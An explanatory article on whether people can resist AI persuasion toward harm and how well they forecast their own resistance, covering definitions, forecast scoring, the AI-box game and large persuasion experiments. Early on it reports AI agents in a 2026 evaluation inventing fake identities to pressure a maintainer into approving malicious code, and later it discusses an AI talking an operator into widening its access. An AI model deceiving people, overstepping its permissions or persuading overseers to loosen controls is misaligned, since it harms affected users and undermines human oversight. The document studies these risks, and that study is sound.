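# Whether people can resist an AI that tries to persuade them into harm, and how well they predict it

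## What counts as persuasion, harm and resistance

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that can hold written conversations, which can change what people believe and do. Research on human resistance to AI persuasion covers how often people give in when an LLM tries to talk them into something harmful, and how well they predict their own behaviour. These predictions matter because some methods of controlling AI require a person's consent before a system gains access or goes ahead with an action. If that person overestimates their ability to resist persuasion, the safeguard is weaker than it looks.

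A case from July 2026 contains most of the elements of persuasion, harm and resistance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a routine cyber evaluation with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during the evaluation. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes AISI on the most serious episode, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. A maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent invented online identities and used them to press for approval. The maintainer refused. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, adds that another person had warned the maintainer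 about the code, and that the agent tried to discredit him from a second fake account.

The agent could use the internet freely, but it could only affect the maintainer by writing to him, so the channel between them was text-only. The maintainer's refusal counts as resistance, which means not doing what the persuader wants, whatever the person says or feels. One refusal by someone who had received a warning does not show how often maintainers refuse.

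### Kinds of influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or action and that the target can, at least in theory, resist. It counts rational persuasion and manipulation, including deception, as persuasion, but not coercion. The right-hand column below applies these terms to invented messages that a maintainer might receive.

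| Term | How it works | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Relevant facts, sound reasons, trustworthy evidence | Genuine test logs showing that the change fixes a crash |
| Manipulation | Exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, and so degrades the person's decision-making | A complaint that he alone is letting the users down |
| Deception | Plants a false belief | A second account, run by the same agent, claims to have reviewed the code |
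| Coercion | Threats or incentives that leave no real choice | A credible threat of violence unless he approves tonight |

The complaint in the second row contains no lie, but El-Sayed and colleagues' account of manipulation doesn't require one. They say manipulation may bypass reason by working below the person's awareness, or counter reason by stirring up guilt or fear that the person consciously feels and that overrides their judgement.

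Google DeepMind's later experiments use the same scheme. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and coercion as a forced narrowing of the person's options. It is less clear what counts as coercion when an AI can only produce text. El-Sayed and colleagues say current systems can't use physical force, but they list threats among the manipulative strategies a model can use, and a model could threaten to publish someone's private messages without any physical force.

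Other publications define persuasion and manipulation differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. That definition may exclude a guilt trip that the target sees through but gives in to anyway, which El-Sayed's definition counts as manipulation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats persuasion as transparent and beneficial, and manipulation as its opposite, covert and potentially harmful. One study's rate of "persuasion" may therefore include conduct that another study's definition leaves out.

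El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the method of persuasion itself. Manipulation damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking even if nothing further happens. Outcome harm results from the changed belief or action. In this scheme, rational persuasion can cause only outcome harm, while manipulation always causes process harm and sometimes causes outcome harm too.

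Akbulut and colleagues keep the distinction but tie outcome harm to the target's self-interest. Their definition is narrower than the 2024 paper's, which gives the example of an AI that manipulates someone into violence against another person. It also fits the maintainer's case poorly, because if he had approved the code, much of the damage would have fallen on whoever installed the software.

### When the arguments are true

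A definition based on the method of persuasion has trouble with cases where a legitimate method leads to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who is persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The child falls ill, even though nobody tampered with the person's reasoning and the decision was sensible given what the person knew.

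If the persuader knows about the allergy and deliberately doesn't mention it, the case counts as manipulation, even though every sentence it writes is still true and relevant. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms that contribute to harmful persuasion, and this kind of omission fits their clause about misrepresenting information.

The case is harder to classify when the AI discloses everything. Imagine an operator who has promised not to widen an AI's access without a second signature. The AI writes that it could do valuable work with wider access, that delay has downsides, and that the second signatory is away until Monday. All of this is true, and the AI also states the risks. The operator thinks it over, finds the argument good, and grants the access without the second signature. By the definitions above, this is rational persuasion and involves no process harm,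 but the operator has broken a duty he accepted. Akbulut and colleagues expressly leave aside when rational persuasion causes harm, which is reasonable in a study of manipulation. But the question matters to anyone who relies on the operator, because they gave him the job so that he would refuse such requests.

That conversation contained no manipulative cues, so even an operator who was good at spotting tricks would have found none to object to. Spotting manipulation and resisting harmful requests are separate abilities, and a test of one does not measure the other.

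Few real conversations are purely rational persuasion or purely manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health evidence while shaming the client's body. They also hold that even a sound argument does not count as rational persuasion if the listener cannot follow its terminology. This matters whenever an AI knows more about a technical subject than the person who has to approve its work.

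### Harm to oneself, harm to others, breach of duty

An action can harm the person who does it, as when someone buys a product they do not need, or it can harm other people. An action also counts as harmful if it breaks a duty the person has accepted, such as a maintainer's duty to review code before approving it, even if nobody suffers. One action can be harmful in all three ways, but people rely on different defences to resist each.

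Someone guarding their own money has a direct interest in getting the answer right, because they bear the loss if they get it wrong. When someone else would bear the loss, concern for the victim or fear of blame holds the person back. A duty often protects against dangers the person cannot see, so keeping it means following the rule even when it looks pointless.

A persuader can also use one of a person's defences to weaken another. A kind person would never knowingly hurt a stranger, but may be the easiest to persuade to break a rule by arguing that the rule hurts strangers, while someone indifferent to that argument might keep following the rule out of habit. So there is little reason to expect that how well someone resists making a bad purchase will predict how well they resist giving an improper approval.

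There is little direct evidence on this point. Sabour and colleagues measured only choices that would hurt the chooser, in hypothetical scenarios about purchases and emotional difficulties. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in one domain (finance, health or public policy) did not strongly predict results in the others. This suggests the same, although a domain is not a kind of harm. Akbulut and colleagues also note that researchers cannot ethically justify causing volunteers real harm, so experiments use small losses and invented products instead.

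### Opinion, intention and deed

A person may come to view a proposal more favorably, then say they will act on it, then act, but persuasion can stop at any of these stages. Researchers often measure the change in opinion because it takes only one rating-scale question.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured all of these stages using real British petitions. Participants rated their support on seven-point scales before and after talking with an AI, then said whether they wished to sign. Those who said yes could go on to a separate website. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address there, agreed to receive messages from the organisation and pressed the button to sign.

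The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in a second study. Neither differed reliably from zero, but with so few conditions the studies could have missed a modest correlation. These figures also compare conditions, so they do not show that an individual's opinions and actions are unrelated. They are still a good reason not to infer actions from opinion scores. Signing a petition is also easy and legal, and people may be less likely to act on a stated intention when the act is dangerous or forbidden.

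### Measuring how far people move

Persuader success is the share of conversations after which the person adopts the persuader's answer. It can include people who would have switched anyway. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer two-option reasoning questions, discuss some of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer, and then answer again. In the last conversation, the AI always disagreed with the student on a question where the student had felt unsure. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance that a student would have switched anyway as (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's initial confidence from 0 to 1. By this formula, a student with no confidence would switch half the time, and a fully certain student would never switch. This baseline averaged 40%, so a persuader success of 60% in that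 conversation would be a gain of 20 percentage points.

Switching answers is not always a mistake, either. In about half of those last conversations, the AI was arguing for the correct answer, so a student who held out against it was wrong. Persuader success measures whether people yield, and yielding can be called a failure of resistance only once we know what the persuader wanted.

The same study also measured change in confidence, which can occur even when someone doesn't switch answers. Confidence ran from −100 (certain of the opposite answer) to +100 (certain of the persuader's answer), and the score was half the change. Someone who went from −20 to +60 changed by 80 and so scored 40 points.

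Studies with a control group usually measure persuasion as a difference in percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues compared people whom an AI had urged to sign with people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. If 30% of the control group sign and 45% of the other group do, the effect is 15 points. Without the control group, a reader might attribute all 45 points to the AI. Studies of harm need a control group too, because some participants in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues moved to a harmful option even after talking with an assistant that had no hidden aim.

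Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the ratio compares the odds in two groups. An odds ratio of 2 can mean a rise from 50% to 67%, or from 2% to a little under 4%, so readers also need the control group's rate to judge how many people yielded. The control participants read cards that already favoured one side, so the ratio measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. In the health experiments the cards were unusually effective, which may partly explain why the AI performed weakly there.

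### Measuring forecasts

Predicted resistance is the probability of resisting that a person gives before the AI tries to persuade them. A single outcome can rarely show that the prediction was wrong, because someone who says 90% still expects to yield one time in ten. Researchers need many predictions to judge calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often people resist.

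The simplest measure is the average gap, which is the mean stated chance of resisting minus the share of people who resist. A positive gap indicates overconfidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each person's stated chance, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if they resisted and 0 if they yielded. A perfect score is 0, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Neither measure directly shows whether forecasts distinguish people who resist from people who yield. To measure that, one can pair each person who resisted with each person who yielded and count how often the resister stated the higher chance, counting a tie as half.

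In this invented example ten people face the same persuader, and six resist.

| Stated chances of resisting | Average gap | Brier score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten say 90% | 30 points | 0.33 | 50% |
| All ten say 60% | 0 points | 0.24 | 50% |
| The six who resist say 100%, the four who yield say 80% | 32 points | 0.26 | 100% |
| The six who resist say 80%, the four who yield say 30% | 0 points | 0.06 | 100% |

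In the first row, each of the six resisters contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the four others contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, so the average over ten people is 0.33. Because everyone gave the same answer, this score is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared gap between the prediction and the share who resisted, (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. The second is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which comes from not knowing who will yield. If all ten had said 60%, the first part would be zero and the score would be 0.24. The group would be perfectly calibrated but still unable to tell which four would yield, and its score would be only slightly better than the 0.25 that people get by always saying 50%.

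The third row has the largest gap in the table, but its forecasts are more useful for choosing a person to hold a permission. An employer who knew that people in this group overrate themselves could still appoint someone who had said 100% over those who said 80%. The employer could correct for the average overestimate by subtracting it, but couldn't use the forecasts to choose between people who all gave the same figure.

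## The AI-box game

The best-known predictions about whether people can resist an AI's persuasion date from 2002, when no program could carry on a serious argument and a human had to play the AI. In the AI-box game, one player acts as an AI confined to a computer, and the other acts as the gatekeeper, who decides whether to let it out. They exchange text for at least two hours. Some gatekeepers who thought they could not lose have let the AI out, and some who kept it in said afterwards that they had been too confident.

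### Where the game came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, devised the game in response to a proposal he kept hearing. Under the proposal, developers would build an AI on sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, and keep it there until it convinced them it was safe. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) presents the dispute as a dialogue. One speaker warns that a "transhuman" AI, which thinks faster and better than people do, would talk someone into releasing it. The other replies that he can always say no, and that he can't imagine anything even a transhuman could say to change that. The first then offers to play the AI himself and pay $10 if he fails.

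Yudkowsky's underlying claim, as he puts it on his web page about the game, is that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". This is far stronger than anything two people can test. His aim for the game itself was more modest, as Yudkowsky (2002) explained in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* to a mailing-list subscriber who doubted that it would prove anything. People kept telling him that nothing could convince them if they didn't want to be convinced, and he wanted to show they were wrong.

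A gatekeeper would have a harder task under the proposal than in the game. Programmers who plan to release an AI once it has proved itself safe have to listen to its case and judge it. The AI is meant to get out by persuading them, and the danger is that they accept a bad case. In the game, the gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none.

### The rules

The first two games came before any written protocol. Yudkowsky drew one up afterwards, and most later players have used it or a variant. These are its main rules:

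- The players write to each other in a private chat for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking throughout. The AI player cannot lose before the time is up, and can still win after it if the gatekeeper goes on talking.
- The AI player may lie, deceive and make threats within the fiction, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The only real money is a sum agreed beforehand, which the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out.
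- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing the words of release does not count. Nor does persuading the gatekeeper to grant a limited internet connection, even if a real AI could escape through it.
- The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including being irrational or dropping out of character.
- Both players reveal only the outcome, unless they agree to reveal more.

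These terms heavily favour the gatekeeper, as Yudkowsky intended. In another message of July 2002, he distinguished the experiment from ordinary role-playing, where players want both sides to have a fair chance. In the experiment, finding that the AI's side had no chance at all would have been an acceptable result.

The gatekeeper also decides whether the AI player broke the rules, because the AI wins only when the gatekeeper announces it. An AI player who cheats can therefore win only if the gatekeeper accepts the cheating, and Yudkowsky argued that persuading the gatekeeper to accept it would itself show something.

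The secrecy rule has caused the most argument. Yudkowsky explained to another subscriber that he didn't want people to read a transcript and decide that they themselves wouldn't have fallen for it, which is harder to do without knowing what happened to the gatekeeper.

### The record

Players have described twelve games in enough detail to compare. Yudkowsky played the AI in five of them and described the last three in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Six more involve Tuxedage, a member of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed. He had already lost once as the AI when he reported two victories, one of them as gatekeeper, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (Tuxedage, 2013). *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* (Datawitch, 2024) describes the twelfth game, which the gatekeeper lost.

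| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | Released |
| Between 2002 and 2008 | Yudkowsky | Three people, one game each | One released, then two held |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | An earlier opponent | Held |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Held |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Released |
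| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | Held |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Held |
| Late 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Released |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | Released |

Gatekeepers let the AI out in six of the twelve games. This is not a reliable estimate of how often people would do so, because players choose whether to play and whether to write about it. Tuxedage, who won two games and lost three as the AI, told readers in 2013 that AI victories were the exception among the many games he knew of.

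Russell and McFadzean both expected to resist, and stood to gain $10 and $20 respectively if they did. According to Yudkowsky, Russell said he found it hard to imagine any combination of words that would make him go against something he had strongly resolved to believe. McFadzean knew that Russell had given in, but said this proved nothing and that he was still convinced nothing could persuade him. When Yudkowsky asked whether a transhuman AI could, McFadzean thought it over and said he couldn't imagine what even such an AI could say to persuade him.

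In the three later games, the gatekeepers put up the money instead, offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could get them to release him. They seemed to him more curious than sincerely convinced that no AI could do it, and he checked that they could afford to lose the money. He won one game and lost two, then stopped, saying he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. Russell Wallace, one of the two gatekeepers who didn't release him, took the question of release seriously but said "at no point was I on the verge of doing it". The quote comes from *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article openly hostile to Yudkowsky.

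SoundLogic was curious going into the game, could not imagine what kind of argument might work, and saw this as a gap in self-knowledge. When asked later whether releasing the AI had been the right decision, SoundLogic was unsure at first but, after much thought, said no. SoundLogic had been willing to release the AI for quite a while, so the decision was not a momentary lapse.

Tuxedage published both players' numerical forecasts for two of the 2013 games, along with the results. Alexei, the gatekeeper in one of them, had called the AI players' victories "weak sauce" and said it wasn't that hard to say no. He put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 2%, while Tuxedage put it at 90%. In the other game, the anonymous gatekeeper put it at less than 1%, and Tuxedage put it at 85%. Each gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have paid a total of $750 if he had lost, but neither let the AI out.

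The gatekeepers' forecasts were much more accurate than Tuxedage's, as measured by Brier scores, where lower is better. Alexei's forecast scored 0.0004 and the other gatekeeper's at most 0.0001. Tuxedage gave them a 10% and a 15% chance of resisting, which scored 0.81 and about 0.72, much worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50% each time.

The gatekeepers nevertheless thought they had been wrong. Alexei won, but said he had come close to losing a couple of times and that Tuxedage had won "in defeating my original over-confidence". He also believed he would have lost without a rule change he had negotiated before play, which let the gatekeeper decide what was true in the fictional world. He had given his 2% estimate before that change. The anonymous gatekeeper had wanted to prove that winning was trivial, and said the game had completely refuted this. He thought there was a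 large chance he would have given in without reading Tuxedage's earlier posts.

These second thoughts deserve some weight, because a person can notice being nearly persuaded. But they are self-reports by people who had just been through a gruelling conversation, and a feeling of having come close can't be turned into a probability. The first forecasts may have been about right and the revised ones too pessimistic.

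Datawitch was certain of winning and dismissed the game as a waste of time when Ra, a housemate, proposed it. They played by text from separate rooms for about four hours, with no money at stake, before Datawitch gave in and released the AI. "Part of me still can't believe it", Datawitch wrote of giving in. Datawitch had believed all along that a superintelligent AI could escape, and had been certain only of beating a human opponent.

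### The argument from the games

People who cite the game against confining an AI behind a human gatekeeper usually have something like this in mind:

1. Some people were sure that they would not release the AI.
2. Some of those people gave way to a human who could only write to them.
3. An AI more capable than that human would be more persuasive.
4. So a person's certainty of holding out is no safeguard against such an AI.

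The first premise is the easiest to accept, though "sure" can mean several things. Russell and McFadzean said they could not imagine what would persuade them, which is a weaker claim than a probability of 99%. Yudkowsky argues that when people can't think of an argument that would convince them, it only means they haven't found one yet. Alexei, who won, came to the same view and called trying to think of such an argument a terrible way to estimate how likely he was to be persuaded.

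Outsiders also have to rely on a gatekeeper's own account of how convinced they were before the game. In July 2002, a subscriber who signed himself Hal (2002) suggested in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game and offer reasons to keep the AI confined, so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's commitment was. The percentages that Tuxedage collected provide some of this evidence, but they come from gatekeepers who went on to keep the AI confined.

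The players were also far from typical. Yudkowsky was responding to people who claimed they couldn't be persuaded, and Tuxedage chose the highest bidders as his September opponents. This doesn't weaken the first premise, which needs only a few confident people, but these games don't show how many people would be equally confident or how many would give in.

### Did they really give way?

There are so few games, and players decide which ones to report, so the gatekeepers' reported defeats could be flukes. A reader of Datawitch's report wondered about this, having "predictably" won as gatekeeper and not thought the game worth reporting.

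Russell, McFadzean and Datawitch were confident and gave way, but selective reporting could make such defeats look more common than they are. If confident gatekeepers yield 2% of the time, three defeats would take about 150 games on average, so players would have had to leave well over a hundred gatekeeper victories unreported. At 10%, three defeats would take about 30 games, which is plausible because the AI Alignment Forum lists 26 trials by one person, Justin Corwin. The record is therefore hard to reconcile with confident people almost never yielding, but it is consistent with nine in ten of them resisting.

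That calculation assumes the three defeats were genuine, which secrecy makes hard to check. A commenter on Datawitch's report pointed out that a gatekeeper might merely have agreed to say that the AI got out. The AI player could have paid for this, or the gatekeeper might have thought the public would benefit from believing that confinement fails. The second motive is plausible because many gatekeepers came from a community that worries about AI.

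Yudkowsky answers that he did not bribe the other player or otherwise violate the spirit of the experiment. A dishonest player would say the same, so his answer carries little weight with anyone who already doubts him. The game between Tuxedage and SoundLogic has better support, because a third person read the logs and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Someone reading the logs can rule out a bribe in the chat, but it is harder to tell whether a player yielded to an argument or decided that yielding would make a useful story.

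Publishing the conversations would help, but players who expected publication would also say different things. Datawitch had said things in the chat that were not for publication, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. Another commenter said that a gatekeeper who expects publication has a strong reason to hold out, to avoid being known for letting the AI out. One proposed compromise is for a trusted person to read each conversation and publicly answer a few set questions, such as whether the AI player offered a real-world bribe. This would protect the players' privacy and still test the most damaging suspicions.

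The secrecy rule stops spectators from feeling falsely immune, but it may also keep future gatekeepers from learning what they might face. The anonymous gatekeeper who won in 2013 credited his win partly to what Tuxedage had already published about earlier games.

### Play money and real stakes

Gatekeepers in the game know that they can't release a real AI. One reader asked Datawitch how the result could then be evidence of how people would behave towards a machine that might be dangerous. Datawitch agreed that the stakes are lower but said the challenge is also much easier, because the gatekeeper has to last two hours instead of doing the job every day, the AI can leave only if the gatekeeper agrees, and the persuader isn't superintelligent. Datawitch did not claim that these differences cancel out, and called the AI players' wins "at least weak evidence" about a real AI.

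The gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in the first of the three high-stakes games later wrote that he had gone in intending not to care about the money, because he wanted to see how Yudkowsky would persuade him. He thought Yudkowsky could not have beaten anyone with a meaningful outside reason to win, whether money or status, and that Yudkowsky lost the next two games because success had made him overconfident.

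The results fit his view. In the three games with $20 or less at stake, two in 2002 and one in 2024, every gatekeeper let the AI out. In the five games where the gatekeeper stood to lose hundreds or thousands of dollars, only one did, and that gatekeeper says he had set the money aside. If stakes made no difference, there would be about a one in fourteen chance (4 ÷ 56) that the four losses in these eight games would include all three low-stakes games.

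That is suggestive, but the games differed in other ways too. The low-stakes gatekeepers of 2002 faced Yudkowsky when he was fresh and had something to prove, and Datawitch faced a housemate. People who put up $750 to win may also have already been more stubborn, rather than becoming so because of the money. Someone would have to assign stakes at random to separate these explanations.

Some sceptics have offered their own bets. In a comment on Datawitch's report, one reader offered to stake $10,000 against $1,000 that no one could get him to release the AI, and predicted that nobody would accept. At those odds, an AI player would break even with about a 9% chance of winning. A lack of takers would not show much, because the AI player also has to put in the work and risk a bad experience. Yudkowsky wrote that losing wrecked him for that day and the next, and Tuxedage said losing felt horrible.

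Money also gives the player a reason to refuse but no reason to consent. A person guarding a real AI might believe that a safe one could do enormous good, or that people were dying because it was confined, so higher stakes would strengthen the case for release as well as the case against it. The former gatekeeper's point about motivation may be right about the game without showing what would happen when a gatekeeper has strong reasons on both sides.

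*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* extends the doubt about stakes to real prisons. It raises the question of whether Yudkowsky, if he can talk his way out of a box about half the time, could also talk a prison guard into letting him go within a few hours. Guards rarely release prisoners voluntarily, even those more intelligent than the guards, and the essay gives this as a reason to be suspicious of the game results.

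The comparison with prison guards is evidence against the view that a clever talker can persuade anyone to do anything. A commenter on Datawitch's report replied that prisoners do escape, but the cases cited were of prisoners slipping away from their guards or their prison, which has little to do with persuasion. A better reply is that a guard's job differs from a gatekeeper's. Nobody asks a guard to decide whether a prisoner is safe to release, and a guard who opened the door would face colleagues, alarms and a criminal charge. In the 2002 proposal, the programmers were supposed to make that decision themselves, based on what the AI told them. The comparison therefore shows that people in a well-designed job can resist persuasion for years, which is evidence about the job as much as about the people (the design of such checks is discussed later).

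The wiki article also claims that Yudkowsky beat his own followers and lost to outsiders, so the results show only how his ideas look to people who already believe them. It gives no evidence about the players' views, and five games are too few to establish a pattern. The idea is still plausible, since someone who already takes machine intelligence seriously has more ways to become absorbed in the conversation. But the people a developer would choose to guard an advanced AI are likely to take it seriously too, so if the objection is right, the game is less relevant to the general public than to them.

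### From a human player to an AI

The game doesn't test the third premise, because every persuader in it was human. Datawitch supports the premise by arguing that a superintelligent AI would be faster, know more, and have far longer than four hours to persuade someone. It could also know the gatekeeper well if it had access to their old messages.

Whether a confined AI would have the advantage of knowing its gatekeeper depends on its developers, who decide what information goes into the box. Ra already knew Datawitch from living together, but a sealed system might know nothing about its gatekeeper. Familiarity didn't help Tuxedage much. He had met Alexei before but misread his personality, and he concluded that knowing each other had handicapped them both.

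According to the wiki article, more intelligence doesn't necessarily mean more persuasive power. People cling to beliefs against overwhelming argument, and a wide gap in intellect can make persuasion harder, as when an adult tries to convince a two-year-old that they don't want a cookie. The child can't follow the adult's reasons, but an AI that understood its gatekeeper would presumably choose reasons the gatekeeper could follow, or rely on something other than reasons. Still, the article is right that the link between intelligence and persuasive power needs evidence, and there might be a limit to how far words can sway a person who has decided to refuse. Experiments with real AI systems, covered in the next section, provide far more direct evidence than the game does.

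The players mostly accept the premise. Alexei put the chance that a superintelligent question-answering AI would beat him at 99% before his game and above 99.9% after it. The anonymous winner raised his estimate from 50% to more than 80%. Both men had just held out against a human, so they were judging how much stronger such an AI would be without any experience of one.

How far the conclusion follows depends on what "no safeguard" means. If it means that a person who feels certain may still give way, one genuine case is enough, and the record more likely than not contains at least one. Even without the third premise, such a case would refute the argument that an AI is safely contained because its gatekeeper could never imagine releasing it.

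"No safeguard" could also mean that an employer can't use confidence to predict who will hold. Testing that would require comparing confident and doubtful gatekeepers facing the same persuader. Of the five who were clearly confident, three gave way (Russell, McFadzean and Datawitch) and two held (Alexei and the anonymous winner). Of the three whom Yudkowsky thought merely curious, one gave way. These numbers are too small to show whether confidence helps, hurts or makes no difference.

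## How strongly AI conversation moves opinions and actions

In the AI-box game, a human stood in for the AI, and the players volunteered. Researchers have since run much larger experiments with real AI systems, randomly assigning thousands of people to a persuasive or neutral conversation. Most of these conversations are about politics, where changing one's mind does no particular harm. In the largest experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes moves average agreement by roughly 9 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, and most of that change disappears within months.

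### Against expert persuaders

Early studies often compared AI with online survey workers who had no training in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with stronger persuaders, including four world champion debaters. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were writing to a human or an AI.

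In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average they moved opinions about 13 points further than the control chat did. The humans did less well:

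| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect above control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Median of about 10,000 career conversations; saw the topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major championships; chose the topics and researched them for about eight paid hours | 8.3 | 4.6 |

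Everyone except the random members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, the elite debaters outperformed people who had no preparation by only 3.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and even the best was 4.0 points below the AI average.

That person was one of 43 debaters who came back for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Coaching raised their persuasive effect by 1.0 point, which is not reliably different from zero.

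The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Its replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI also made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

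The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write, not from finding better things to say. The set-up may have exaggerated that lead, because the platform stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. A campaigner with prepared answers would be faster.

### Signatures and money

The petition experiments described earlier measured actions as well as opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, who talked for about seven minutes with models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. People whom the AI urged to sign were more likely to sign than people who had a neutral chat, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

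Opinions changed much less, with support for the petition rising by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. A further analysis suggests that this is because the AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who already did. Much of its effect came from getting sympathetic people to act, which is different from getting people to do something they oppose. It could matter just as much, though, if the person guarding an AI already partly believes that it deserves more freedom.

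The AI's use of facts may partly explain the mismatch between opinions and signatures noted in the first section. Conditions in which people said they had learned a lot changed opinions more, but did not have larger effects on signing. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

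In the first experiment, people could also click up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition, which was more tedious than signing. The AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer reliable when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

In the last experiment of the contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

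The AI's effect on the amount donated was therefore about three times the canvassers', but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and much of the remaining difference in donations came from larger gifts by those who gave. The difference in the share who gave is more useful than the ratio for judging how many people an AI can get to do something.

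### True answers and false ones

A petition has no correct answer, so these results can't show whether the AI informed people or misled them. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used quiz questions instead. In their main experiment, 888 people each answered ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader, and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model now several generations old. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

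Claude succeeded in persuading people 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. When arguing for the right answer, Claude succeeded 88.6% of the time and the humans 85.1%. When arguing for the wrong answer, Claude succeeded 45.7% of the time and the humans 35.4%.

The 45.7% overstates Claude's influence, because people working alone already chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time. The change in accuracy is a better measure. People got 70% of the questions right on their own, 62% when a paid human argued for the wrong answer, and 55% when Claude did. Claude lowered accuracy about twice as much as the human did, but people still got more than half the questions right.

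Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly one point with each further question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. The humans' success stayed level. Almost all of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer, as one would expect if people were learning to distrust it. A later section covers the effect of a persuader's track record.

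In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3, another older model, was more persuasive than humans only when arguing for wrong answers. This evidence is weaker because Liu and colleagues compared the model with human persuaders from the first experiment instead of randomly assigning people to a human or the model.

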